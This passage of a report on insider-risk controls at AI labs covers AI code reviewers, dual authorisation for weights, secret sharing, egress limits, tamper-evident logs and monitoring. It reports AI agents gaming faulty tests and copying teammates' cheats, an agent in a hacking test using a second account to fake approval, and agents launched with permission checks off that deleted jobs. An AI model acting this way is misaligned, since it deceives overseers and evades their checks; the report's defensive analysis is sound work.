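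When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's previous work, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents copied the cheat partly because its acceptance implied that cheating was allowed. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

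The experiment closest to code review used gpt-5.6-luna as both worker and reviewer. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is evidence that a model can catch misconduct by its own copies, at least when the misconduct is fairly obvious in the code. But rejecting the cheats did not stop the behaviour from spreading. Of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 also cheated, even though nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected.

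Honest agents could help by posting a warning in the team's chat, but the timing mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if it already had. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

The results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did, so a lab should test its own agents in its own setting. The tasks were also limited to programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Gaming a faulty test is very different from helping an employee hide a backdoor, and nobody in the study was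 trying to trick the reviewer.

In the study, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. An AI reviewer should therefore start with no memory of earlier work and see the change itself, but not the author's conversation or a list of what earlier reviewers let through.

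A lab could also use a model from a different developer, which is less likely to make the same mistakes, though the lab might not want to show a competitor its training code. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs each step, so that conspirators could not count on being paired. A lab could also assign its AI reviewers at random, making it harder for an insider to rehearse against the right one.

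For now, an AI reviewer is best used in addition to a human second person. Anthropic described roughly this arrangement in 2025. It used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to recheck small updates to changes that people had already approved. Human review is most needed for changes that affect the training data of a model due for release, the safety tests, the logging system, or the AI reviewer's own instructions.

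## How does dual authorisation protect model weights, and when does it fail?

Requests to access a model's weights should be rare and specific, which makes them well suited to approval by a second person. How much this protects the weights depends on who the approver is and what the requester can do once approved.

### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic described its version of dual authorisation in May 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights logs in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough, and gives a reason for the request. A second person must authorise the request when it is made, so nobody can collect approvals in advance. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

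The expiry deals with staff keeping old permissions as they change jobs, a problem that Martin and Mercer noticed. It also makes monitoring easier. When nobody has standing access, any access without a matching approval is a reason to investigate, whereas if 200 engineers can open the weights whenever they like, security staff have to judge whether each access looks normal.

According to Anthropic, dual authorisation makes it less likely that a thief who takes over a single account will reach the weights. It works well against an outsider because the approver can phone the employee and ask whether the request is real. It is weaker against insiders who can ask for access, because a dishonest employee would say yes. Anthropic's security standard does not claim to stop such insiders.

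Setting permission to expire also doesn't protect against copies made before it does. At a gigabyte a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, copying a terabyte takes about 17 minutes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed several controls on what an approved person can do next. Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights. Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and technical rules block anyone from writing the weights to storage outside the company's secure area.

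### What the labs say now

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still displays an October 2024 plan to end persistent, high-privilege access to the weights and give researchers tools that work without direct access to them. By February 2026, it also required a second employee's approval for some sensitive resources other than the weights. This requirement was still on Anthropic's list of controls in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a security blog. But Anthropic had removed caveats on six of the ten listed controls from the public version, and did not identify the six. Withholding the caveats is reasonable because a list of exceptions would help a thief, but it also prevents outsiders from telling how complete the control is.

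OpenAI has published less detail. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for approval by several people for sensitive actions, encryption of unreleased weights and restrictions on outgoing data. In a separate document on its work with foreign governments, OpenAI promised that nobody would get access to its models without its direct approval, which could mean approval by one manager.

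METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Google DeepMind's safety framework. It lists the security of model weights as a common element, but a company could meet such a commitment without requiring a second approver. Google's rule that a second engineer must review most code changes, described in the previous section, is also different from a rule about who may open a weights file.

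It would be useful to know how many access requests each lab receives and how many its approvers refuse. A lab could probably publish both numbers without helping a thief.

### Splitting the key

Software enforces two-party control, so an administrator who can change that software may be able to disable the control. A stronger arrangement is to encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key among several people. The standard method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It divides the key among *n* people so that any *m* of them can recover it, while fewer than *m* learn nothing about it.

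Suppose a lab wants any two of three people, Alice, Ben and Chloe, to be able to recover a key, which for simplicity is the number 7. The lab picks another number at random, say 5, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*. Alice gets the height of the line at *x* = 1, which is 12. Ben gets the height at *x* = 2, which is 17, and Chloe gets the height at *x* = 3, which is 22. The key is the height at *x* = 0, which nobody gets.

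If Ben and Chloe combine their numbers, they can see that the line rises by 5 at each step. They go back two steps from Ben's 17 and get 7. Alice alone knows only one point, and a line through it could start at any height.

This toy version leaks a little, because Alice might guess that the key is a small number. Real systems use enormous random numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime number, as hours wrap around at 12. Someone with one share then knows no more about the key than someone with none. To require three people, the lab would replace the line with a curve that takes three points to determine. The general formula is:

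*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₘ₋₁*x*ᵐ⁻¹ (mod *p*)

Here *s* is the key, *p* is the prime, the *a*'s are random numbers, and person number *i* gets *f*(*i*).

A 2-of-3 split also lets the lab recover the key if one person loses their share. If each person has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two of the three are corrupt is about 1 in 3,400. A 3-of-5 split lowers it to about 1 in 100,000, but the lab then has to get three people together every time it needs the key.

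Secret sharing is weakest when the holders combine their shares, because whoever controls the machine that rebuilds the key could keep a copy. A lab can rebuild the key inside a tamper-resistant hardware device, or use more elaborate cryptography in which each holder performs part of the decryption and nobody ever assembles the key. Even then, the decrypted weights end up on a computer. A model that serves customers stays decrypted on many chips around the clock, and key holders could not gather every time a server restarted. Secret sharing is therefore best for backups, retired models and master keys that the lab rarely needs.

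### Who chooses the approver?

If 1% of a lab's staff are corrupt and the system assigns approvers at random, 1 request in 100 comes from a corrupt person, and 1 in 100 of those goes to a corrupt approver. Both people are therefore corrupt in 1 request in 10,000.

If the requester can choose among 50 approvers, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If corrupt requesters can find that person, a corrupt pair is possible in about 1 request in 250, 40 times as often.

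These figures assume that requesters are as likely to be corrupt as approvers, that one person's corruption is independent of another's, and that honest approvers always refuse a dishonest request. The second calculation also assumes that a corrupt requester knows whom to ask. That is doubtful for someone acting alone, because sounding out colleagues risks exposure.

Collusion is much more plausible if a foreign government or a criminal group has recruited both people. Suppose it has recruited the requester and one of the 50 approvers. If the requester can choose the approver, the pair succeeds every time, but if the approver is assigned at random, they have a 1 in 50 chance on each request.

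The requester might then keep withdrawing and resubmitting requests until the accomplice is assigned as approver. After 35 attempts, the chance that this has happened would be slightly better than even. The lab can prevent this by keeping the same approver when someone resubmits a request, and by investigating people who withdraw a lot of them. It also needs to avoid a predictable rota, or the requester can wait for the accomplice's shift.

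A randomly assigned approver may not understand the request. For the most valuable models, a lab could require two approvals, one from an expert on the relevant system and one from a person chosen at random. Anthropic's May 2025 description does not specify who the second person is or whether the requester can choose them.

### Approval by habit and by deception

Honest approvers also make mistakes. If they let through one dishonest request in five, a corrupt requester with a randomly assigned approver succeeds about 21% of the time, and a theft gets approved in about 1 request in 480 instead of 1 in 10,000. Honest but careless approvers account for about 95% of those approvals. Such a lab would gain more from making its approvers pay attention than from finding the corrupt ones.

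The one-in-five figure is invented, but there is evidence that people stop checking carefully. Anthropic's coding agent usually asks a staff member for approval before running a command they have not already allowed. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It thought reviewers had probably become less careful because almost nothing they reviewed was malicious. Most users also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

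People may take more care over a colleague's request for the weights because it is rarer and obviously more serious. A lab could test this by occasionally sending approvers fake requests with something wrong in them and counting how many they refuse.

A careful approver can still be deceived. Suppose Robin, the corrupt researcher from the previous section, asks for an hour's access to find out why a checkpoint will not load. The fault is real, so everything the approver can check is true, but she cannot know what else he will do during the hour.

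The lab can reduce this risk by asking the approver to approve a specific action instead of a period of access. Robin would submit a short diagnostic program, the approver would read it, and the system would run it and give him only the error report. This takes longer, and an engineer often cannot say in advance which tests a fault will require. But it would handle routine jobs, such as copying a model between approved clusters, without anyone opening the file.

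Dual authorisation can also fail when one person or AI agent controls both accounts. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested AI agents on a hacking challenge with live internet access. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and, according to ai.rud.is, used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. Physical security keys make this harder if the lab gives each key to a person it has identified and requires both the requester and the approver to use their own.

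### Emergencies and exceptions

A lab needs a way to access its systems when the approval system breaks. The usual solution is an emergency account that one person can use alone but that immediately alerts several others, much like Google's emergency override for software. Few emergencies require copying the weights, so the account can be limited to repairs.

Exceptions can be more dangerous than emergencies because they attract less notice and often remain in place after the reason for them has passed. In 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce its own exceptions and wanted better figures on whether staff resolved them on time.

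An incident in Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how a forgotten exception can undermine controls. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic wasn't logging the employee's use of AI, so it discovered the agents only because of the damage. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. Nobody seems to have meant harm, but a dishonest employee could have exploited the same gap.

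Servers are another, permanent exception because they load the weights automatically when they start, and having a person approve each load would be impractical. An employee who can change the software on those servers may therefore be able to reach the weights without requesting access. Anthropic's 2024 plan dealt with this by combining approval for access with compulsory review of the code that runs on its live systems.

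### What auditors found at the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly introduced two-person control after Edward Snowden leaked secret documents to journalists in 2013. Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator in Hawaii, had copied a large number of documents, about 1.5 million according to the Defense Department, and gave journalists some of them. US prosecutors have charged him, but he has not stood trial. The security company Sophos wrote that he had tricked colleagues into giving him their login details, which he denies.

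In June 2013 the NSA began 40 security projects, one of which required two people for access to data centres and machine rooms. Two years later, the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40.

The Department of Defense Inspector General then checked seven projects that it considered especially important, visited four sites, and published its findings in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The agency had fully carried out two of the seven projects and part of another two, including two-person access. It had no guidance on managing the keys, and the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites. They also criticised the agency for not monitoring people and equipment closely enough inside the rooms. Two people might have to enter together, but either could then reach the machines with little to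 prevent it.

The NSA had not effectively carried out the other three projects. It was supposed to reduce the number of people with privileged access, but it had not known how many there were before the leak, and it no longer had the spreadsheet tracking them. It revoked some users' privileges and made them reapply, but the total then rose steadily. The number of staff who could move data on removable media also rose. The auditors concluded that the agency had reported projects as complete when it had made only partial progress.

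The NSA replied that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that its layers of defence had significantly reduced the risk. The auditors accepted that it had reduced some of the risk. But in 2018 the agency's inspector general was still finding plans for multi-person access that nobody had carried out, according to a news report reposted on the Interesting People mailing list.

The audit cannot show how common the failures were across the agency, because the auditors did not choose the four sites at random and the public version of their findings is heavily redacted. It does show that a security agency with strong reason to fix the problem could believe it had a two-person rule when it had only partly implemented one. An AI lab that wants to avoid this should have someone outside the security team test whether one person can get access alone.

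### Slowing down the data

An egress limit is useful when approval has already failed. As Anthropic explains, it gives security systems a chance to detect the unusual traffic and block it before the whole file has gone. The time a thief needs is simple to calculate:

time to copy = size of file ÷ speed of connection

A hypothetical 1-terabyte file takes about 28 hours to transfer at 10 megabytes a second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second. The table applies the same two limits to other file sizes.

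| What the thief sends | At 10 megabytes a second | At 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| A 4-terabyte model | 4.6 days | 463 days |
| A 1-terabyte model | 28 hours | 116 days |
| The 1-terabyte model, compressed to a quarter of its size | 7 hours | 29 days |
| A small 20-gigabyte model | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |

Compression matters because a thief does not need a perfect copy. Developers often round each weight to fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, and the model usually loses only some of its ability. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was a compressed version. A lab should base its limit on the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing.

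Smaller models, which labs train to imitate their larger ones, are harder to protect this way because someone could copy out a 20-gigabyte model over a weekend even under the stricter limit. The lab has to rely more on controlling who can open the smaller models' files.

The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic on all outgoing routes. Ten connections at 100 kilobytes a second each would cut the time needed to send a terabyte from 116 days to less than 12. Slowing a transfer helps only if somebody notices it. A thief who used 1% of the stricter limit would be very hard to spot, but would need almost 32 years to send a terabyte.

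A popular model may send customers far more than 100 kilobytes of text every second, and an insider who controlled the servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in that text. One defence is to check that each answer is what the model would have produced. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. The prototype was meant to detect tampering, but the same check should also make it harder to smuggle data out in the outputs.

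None of this slows a person with a portable drive. At 200 megabytes a second, copying a terabyte takes under an hour and a half, and the person can carry the drive out in a pocket. This is why the NSA's unlocked racks mattered. Anthropic added physical security at data centres to its goals in October 2026, as it was building more of its own data centres. It had also tested how its work would run on networks cut off from the internet, but said it had not focused on the corresponding physical security.

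### When nothing leaves the building

Dual authorisation covers people who open the weights, but not the thousands of others who can send requests to the model. An employee who wants the model to do something harmful may therefore not need access to the weights.

Anthropic's August 2026 report describes one such case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This may be the same episode that Bloomberg reported in April. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, so neither dual authorisation for weights nor an egress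 limit would have helped.

The same report disclosed a much larger gap. For eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off for all traffic from the roughly 50,000 contractors who rate the model's answers. Only the contracting companies had vetted these people. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Requiring a second person's approval would be valuable here, because turning off a safeguard for thousands of people is a rare decision that an approver has time to consider.

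Nobody can approve every request that staff make, so labs depend on monitoring. Anthropic's monitors sample only a small share of some internal traffic. The rate was 0.2% for requests that use tools but do not come from the common coding agents. If the monitors sample each request independently, the chance that they would examine at least one of 100 such requests is about 18%. The monitors are also meant mainly to catch misbehaving models. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and models.

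Confidential computing can protect weights while a model is running. The processor keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's administrator cannot read it. Before the weights arrive, the chip calculates a cryptographic hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. A separate service checks the hash against a list of approved programs and releases the decryption key only if it finds a match. If the approved program also has no way to log in, the lab's own engineers can run the model without being able to see or copy its weights.

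This would stop an administrator from copying the weights out of memory, and a technician from starting the server with altered software. Someone who can add a program to the approved list could still bypass it, so changes to that list also need dual authorisation. The hardware is also vulnerable. In 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack in which a person with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from several manufacturers' products using cheap equipment. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need to see its weights, so the method suits finished products better than experiments.

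Confidential computing does not stop a model from carrying out a harmful request from someone with permission to use it. It could even make the misuse harder to discover, since a system that hides its memory from administrators may also hide users' requests. To detect such misuse, a lab would have to run its monitor inside the protected system and send the alerts to someone other than the people being monitored.

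## How does a tamper-evident log work, and what can it not show?

Monitoring depends on logs, and an administrator can usually edit an ordinary log. Suppose Sam, who runs a lab's storage servers, copies a checkpoint to a portable drive. The server records the copy, but Sam can delete that line from the log. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that people can also remove, edit or even regenerate ordinary training logs after a run without leaving evidence.

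Scientists used to protect their records from tampering by keeping them in a bound notebook. Its numbered pages were sewn in, so tearing one out left a gap, and a notary or manager signed it from time to time. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for a digital equivalent, because a file can be changed without leaving any sign. Their solution is the basis of most tamper-evident logs. An insider can still alter such a log, but anyone who has kept a short fingerprint of the earlier version can detect the change.

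### Linking the entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The computer hashes each entry together with the hash before it:

hash 1 = H(entry 1)

hash 2 = H(hash 1, entry 2)

hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3)

Here H is the cryptographic hash function. The table shows what happens if Sam changes the second entry to "Sam checks free disk space". Its four-character hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

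| Original entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sam logs in | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Sam copies checkpoint 40 to a portable drive | b409 | 52fa |
| 3. Sam logs out | e83d | 0a96 |

If Sam changes only the text, the second entry no longer matches its stored hash. If he replaces that hash as well, the third entry's hash is wrong. He can recalculate the whole chain, but it will end in 0a96, and an auditor who wrote down e83d the day before will know that something has changed.

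Haber and Stornetta wanted to prove when someone had written a document, even if the company issuing the time-stamps was dishonest. Each certificate in their scheme contains information from the one before. The company cannot insert a document into last month's sequence, because customers already hold the certificates that followed. It can only cheat by inventing a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious person who might check it. Surety, a commercial time-stamping company, has used the idea since 1995 and made false chains harder to pass off by printing its latest hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020).

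Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, added a secret key that changes after every entry. The machine uses the key to compute a code for each entry, then replaces the key with a hash of itself and destroys the old one. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so a hacker who takes over the machine on Tuesday cannot forge the codes for Monday's entries. The hacker can still delete those entries, but a trusted second machine that holds the original key will detect the deletion when the two next communicate.

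This works better against a break-in than against Sam, who may have controlled the server since it was installed and could have saved the first key. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes. Sam would then have to alter the logs on several machines, including some that he may not run.

### From a chain to a tree

Long chains are slow to check. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that an auditor might need 800 megabytes of data to confirm that a single event was in a chain of 80 million. They used a Merkle tree instead, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. This last hash is called the root. A tree with eight entries looks like this:

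```
                      H(1–8)
                /                \
          H(1–4)                  H(5–8)
         /      \                /      \
    H(1–2)    H(3–4)        H(5–6)    H(7–8)
     /  \      /  \          /  \      /  \
    H1  H2    H3  H4        H5  H6    H7  H8
```

Suppose an auditor has the root, H(1–8), and wants to check whether entry 3 is in the log. Sam's server sends entry 3 and three hashes: H4, H(1–2) and H(5–8). The auditor hashes entry 3 to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H(3–4), combines that with H(1–2) to get H(1–4), and combines that with H(5–8). If the result equals the root, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the auditor received it. This is called an inclusion proof, and it works without the auditor seeing any other entry.

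A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, a root that combined H(1–4) with H(5–6). The log now has eight entries, and the server sends H(1–4), H(5–6) and H(7–8). The auditor first combines H(1–4) with H(5–6), which should give the old root. They then combine H(5–6) with H(7–8), and H(1–4) with the result, which should give the new root. If Sam has changed entry 2 since the old root was saved, H(1–4) is different, and no set of hashes he could feasibly find will produce both roots.

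The proofs stay small because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold:

hashes in an inclusion proof ≈ log₂(number of entries)

Proving that an entry is in a log of about a million entries (2²⁰) takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that an event was among 80 million, and could add 1,750 events a second on a single processor core in 2009.

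Certificate Transparency uses almost the same tree for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The logs let a website's owner discover a certificate that someone issued in the site's name without permission. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) sets out the rules for the proofs.

### Who keeps the root?

If Sam controls the only copy of the root, the tree is no better than an ordinary log. He can change an entry, recalculate everything above it and present the new root as the original. The lab therefore has to send each root promptly to someone he has no power over, such as an outside auditor. Sam can still rewrite anything he logged after the last root went out, which gives him up to a day if the lab sends roots daily but very little time if it sends them every minute.

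Sending the root outside reveals almost nothing about the lab's work. An inclusion proof can reveal more, because it contains the hashes of other entries. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, warns that hashing does not hide information that is easy to guess. If an entry can only be "approved" or "refused", an outsider with its hash can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

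A dishonest operator could also keep two logs. Sam might show the outside auditor a version that omits his copying of checkpoint 40, and show the lab's security team the real one. Each version has its own root and valid proofs, so neither group would find anything wrong alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a Certificate Transparency log can show different users different versions, and leave the remedy to other systems. To detect this, the people checking the log have to compare the roots they received.

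Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an outside party that signs a root only after checking that it is consistent with every root it has signed before. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, published on transparency.dev, a site for developers of such logs, recommends accepting a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If *N* of *M* witnesses must sign, any two groups of signers have at least 2*N* − *M* members in common. With 15 witnesses and a minimum of eight signatures, two conflicting versions could both be accepted only if at least one witness signed both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If three of the 15 might be dishonest, the minimum must rise to ten.

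According to the site, trusted custodians run 15 such devices, but a single team operates the network and wants more independent organisations to join. An AI lab would have the same problem if all its witnesses were contractors who depended on it for business. Witnesses also never look at the entries, so they can confirm that everyone has seen the same log, but not that Sam was allowed to copy the checkpoint.

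### Signing AI models

Developers already use public logs of this kind for AI models they release. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool for signing models of any type or size, which a group that included Google and NVIDIA staff announced in April 2025. The recommended way to use it is with Sigstore, a service that spares developers from looking after a long-lived secret key.

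According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training software requests a certificate tied to the identity of the developer or the program. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The software then puts the signature and the certificate in a public log, and anyone who downloads the model can check that the files match the signature.

One stated aim is to prevent a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it. An insider who can use the company's identity could still produce a valid signature, but it would appear in the public log. Someone at the company has to watch the log for signatures the company did not authorise, since outsiders cannot tell them apart from authorised ones. Sigstore has also redesigned its log with built-in witnesses, as its *Rekor v2* explains.

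NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. IBM signs some of its Granite models but describes the feature as experimental. A lab that keeps its weights secret could run a private version of the same system and check the signature each time a server loads a model.

A valid signature does not show that the process before it was sound. Google (2025) says that signing lets users trust a model, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Robin, the researcher who slipped harmful examples into a dataset, could therefore produce a properly signed model. Sigstore's developers hope to extend signing to datasets, which would help investigators identify the examples Robin used but would not show that they were harmful.

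### What should a lab record?

When an AI system causes harm, its operator often cannot work out which version was running, who approved it or why someone changed it, because the records are scattered across tools and emails. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording technical events and human decisions in one hash-chained log. The decisions include approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements, such as a statement that an evaluation is complete. Each entry names the person responsible and gives their reasons.

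Their event types cover training, testing and deployment, but a lab worried about insiders would also need to log reads of the model weights. The table lists the most important events for such a lab to log.

| Event | What to record | What a reviewer should compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads or copies weights | Person or program, checkpoint's hash, destination, amount of data | The approved request and the network's own count of outgoing data |
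| Someone launches or restarts a run | Person, starting checkpoint, hashes of the code, data and settings | The versions that a second person approved |
| Someone changes data or code | Author, reviewer, hashes before and after | The list of people allowed to review that file |
| Someone approves or refuses a request | Requester, approver, exact action, reason | What the requester did next |
| Someone uses an exception or emergency account | Control set aside, reason, expiry time | Whether the exception has ended |
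| Someone changes or searches the log system | Person, change or search, reason | An open investigation or maintenance request |

Software can make many of these comparisons. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a rule that no deployment may go ahead without an earlier approval covering it. Evaluation results also belong in the log, each tied to the hash of the model tested.

For the most serious actions, the system should save the log entry before it allows the action, because a crash between the action and a later save would destroy the record. Beshane measured how much this wait slowed a prototype that approves or refuses AI requests. When the prototype signed each record but did not wait for the disk, it handled about 27,000 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited, it handled about 240 a second, and the delay rose to 16 milliseconds. That might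 be too slow for a popular chatbot, but a person opening a weights file would not notice it. Beshane's system also stops if it cannot write a record, and a lab could similarly block access to its weights whenever the log fails.

### False entries and missing ones

Hashing protects false entries as well as true ones. If Robin writes that he needs a checkpoint to fix a fault, the log will preserve his words and the time, whatever his real purpose. Google's entry system accurately logged each scan of Linwei Ding's badge, but someone else scanned it while Ding was in China. Haber and Stornetta also caution that a time-stamp is generally evidence only that nobody has back-dated a document, since the author could have written it long before it was stamped.

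If nobody recorded an event, there is nothing to check, as Anthropic found after AI agents deleted jobs on its cluster. If Sam pulls a disk out of an unlocked rack, or reads the weights through a program that does not write to the log, every proof will still succeed. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken control of the machine, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes.

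A lab can make it harder to leave an event out of the log by recording it in two places. The storage server might log a read of the weights while network equipment, run by another team, records how much data leaves. An insider who controls only one of these systems would have to falsify both records to hide the transfer.

Entries can also go missing by accident. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) put several logging systems under heavy load and found that existing ones lost between 31% and 98% of their data, while their own design lost almost none. These were stress tests, so losses in normal use should be lower. But training clusters are busy, and if gaps are common, a guilty administrator can blame a deliberate one on overload. The paper also describes attacks that exploit the short delay between an event and its entry in the log, when an intruder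 may be able to alter the still unprotected record.

### Someone has to read the log

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares an unread log to a shop's security cameras with nobody watching the screens. The footage may help the police later, but the thief has already left. Google's unread records of Ding's uploads were much the same. At a lab, prompt review matters most for the weights, since nobody can recall a stolen copy.

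The reviewer also needs a full copy of the log. A search tool run by Sam could leave out the entries that incriminate him, and an ordinary Merkle proof cannot show that search results are complete. The site therefore advises anyone checking a log to download every entry, even if they are responsible for only some of them.

Some false entries can be recognised by only one person. An employee knows which files they opened, just as a website's owner knows which certificates they requested. A lab could send staff a monthly list of the sensitive actions recorded under their names and ask them to report any they don't recognise. This would expose some use of stolen passwords and borrowed accounts, but not theft by employees using their own accounts, since they would not report themselves.

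### Thirty-three alerts

No reviewer can read millions of entries closely, so labs use software to pick out suspicious behaviour. Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff, of whom 3 are dishonest, and its software catches 95% of dishonest people and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It would flag about 30 honest people and about 3 dishonest ones.

The detector will flag about 3 dishonest people (95% of 3 is 2.85) and about 30 honest ones (1% of 2,997). Of 33 alerts, only about 3 are real, so a person flagged by the detector has roughly a 9% chance of being dishonest. The general formula is:

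chance that an alert is real = *d* × *c* ÷ (*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*)

Here *d* is the share of staff who are dishonest, *c* is the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of honest staff it wrongly flags. Even if the detector caught every dishonest person, the chance that a flagged person is dishonest would still be only 9%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that chance to about 49%.

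Nobody knows the true values for an AI lab, and the share of dishonest staff is especially uncertain. If only one person in 3,000 is dishonest, about 97% of the alerts will be false.

Investigators should therefore treat an alert from such a detector as a reason to look at other evidence. If a second test with the same accuracy were applied only to the 33 people, it would flag about 3 of them, and around 90% of those alerts would be real. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. An engineer who repairs training runs at night might trigger one alert for working odd hours and another for opening unusual files, both for the same innocent reason.

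Specific rules, such as investigating any read of the weights without a matching approval, should work better than a general score for suspicious behaviour. An investigator can check most of these mismatches in minutes, so a lab with few staff should start with them. Otherwise its investigators may spend most of their time clearing honest colleagues and, after enough false alarms, begin closing cases without much thought, as approvers do when nearly every request is harmless.

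### What monitoring does to honest staff

If the lab runs its detector every month and the mistakes are independent, an honest employee has about an 11% chance of a false alert within a year, which would affect around 340 people. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, because storage administrators handle large files and staff with family abroad log in from other countries. A detector that flags foreign travel could keep staff of some nationalities under almost constant investigation without catching many more thieves.

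A false accusation of theft can also provoke the kind of insider harm it was meant to prevent, because computer sabotage often follows a bad event at work. Heavy monitoring may discourage tips too, since a whistleblower who gathers documents can look much like a thief in a log.

The lab can reduce the harm by starting with the least intrusive check. For an unusual download, the investigator might first look for an approval, then ask the team's manager about the project without naming anyone, and read the employee's messages only if the download is still unexplained. The employee should have a chance to explain before anyone makes a decision about their job. If the explanation proves sound, the alert should not stay in their personnel file. An investigator may sometimes need to cut off access to the weights immediately to prevent a possible theft, but can describe this as a precaution and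 restore access quickly.

Investigators need controls too, because someone who can search every colleague's activity could use that access to settle a grudge or find a whistleblower. A lab could log any search for a named employee and require a second person to approve it. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme encrypts each entry with its own key, so a lab could let an investigator read records of access to model weights but not records of private messages.

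Deleting old records would also protect staff, but a tamper-evident log is supposed to expose deletions. Crosby and Wallach designed a log that can drop old entries under a rule agreed in advance and still prove that nobody removed anything else. A lab could use this to delete routine records of staff activity after a year or two, while keeping records of approvals and reads of the weights for much longer.

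## How could a safety record be falsified, and who would notice?

A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones. Suppose Nina runs the team that tests new models for hacking ability. As in the earlier example, the lab requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of 100 hacking tasks. The new model completes 55 on average, so it needs the safeguards, which would delay the launch by two months. Nina's bonus depends on the launch date.

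### Getting the model under the line

Nina could falsify the result by writing "44" without running the test, or by changing successes to failures until the total is low enough.

She could also report selectively. A model's answers vary from run to run. If this one has a 55% chance at each task, it will complete fewer than 50 in about 13% of runs. Nina can run the test ten times and report only the lowest score. Her chance of getting at least one score under 50 is:

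1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

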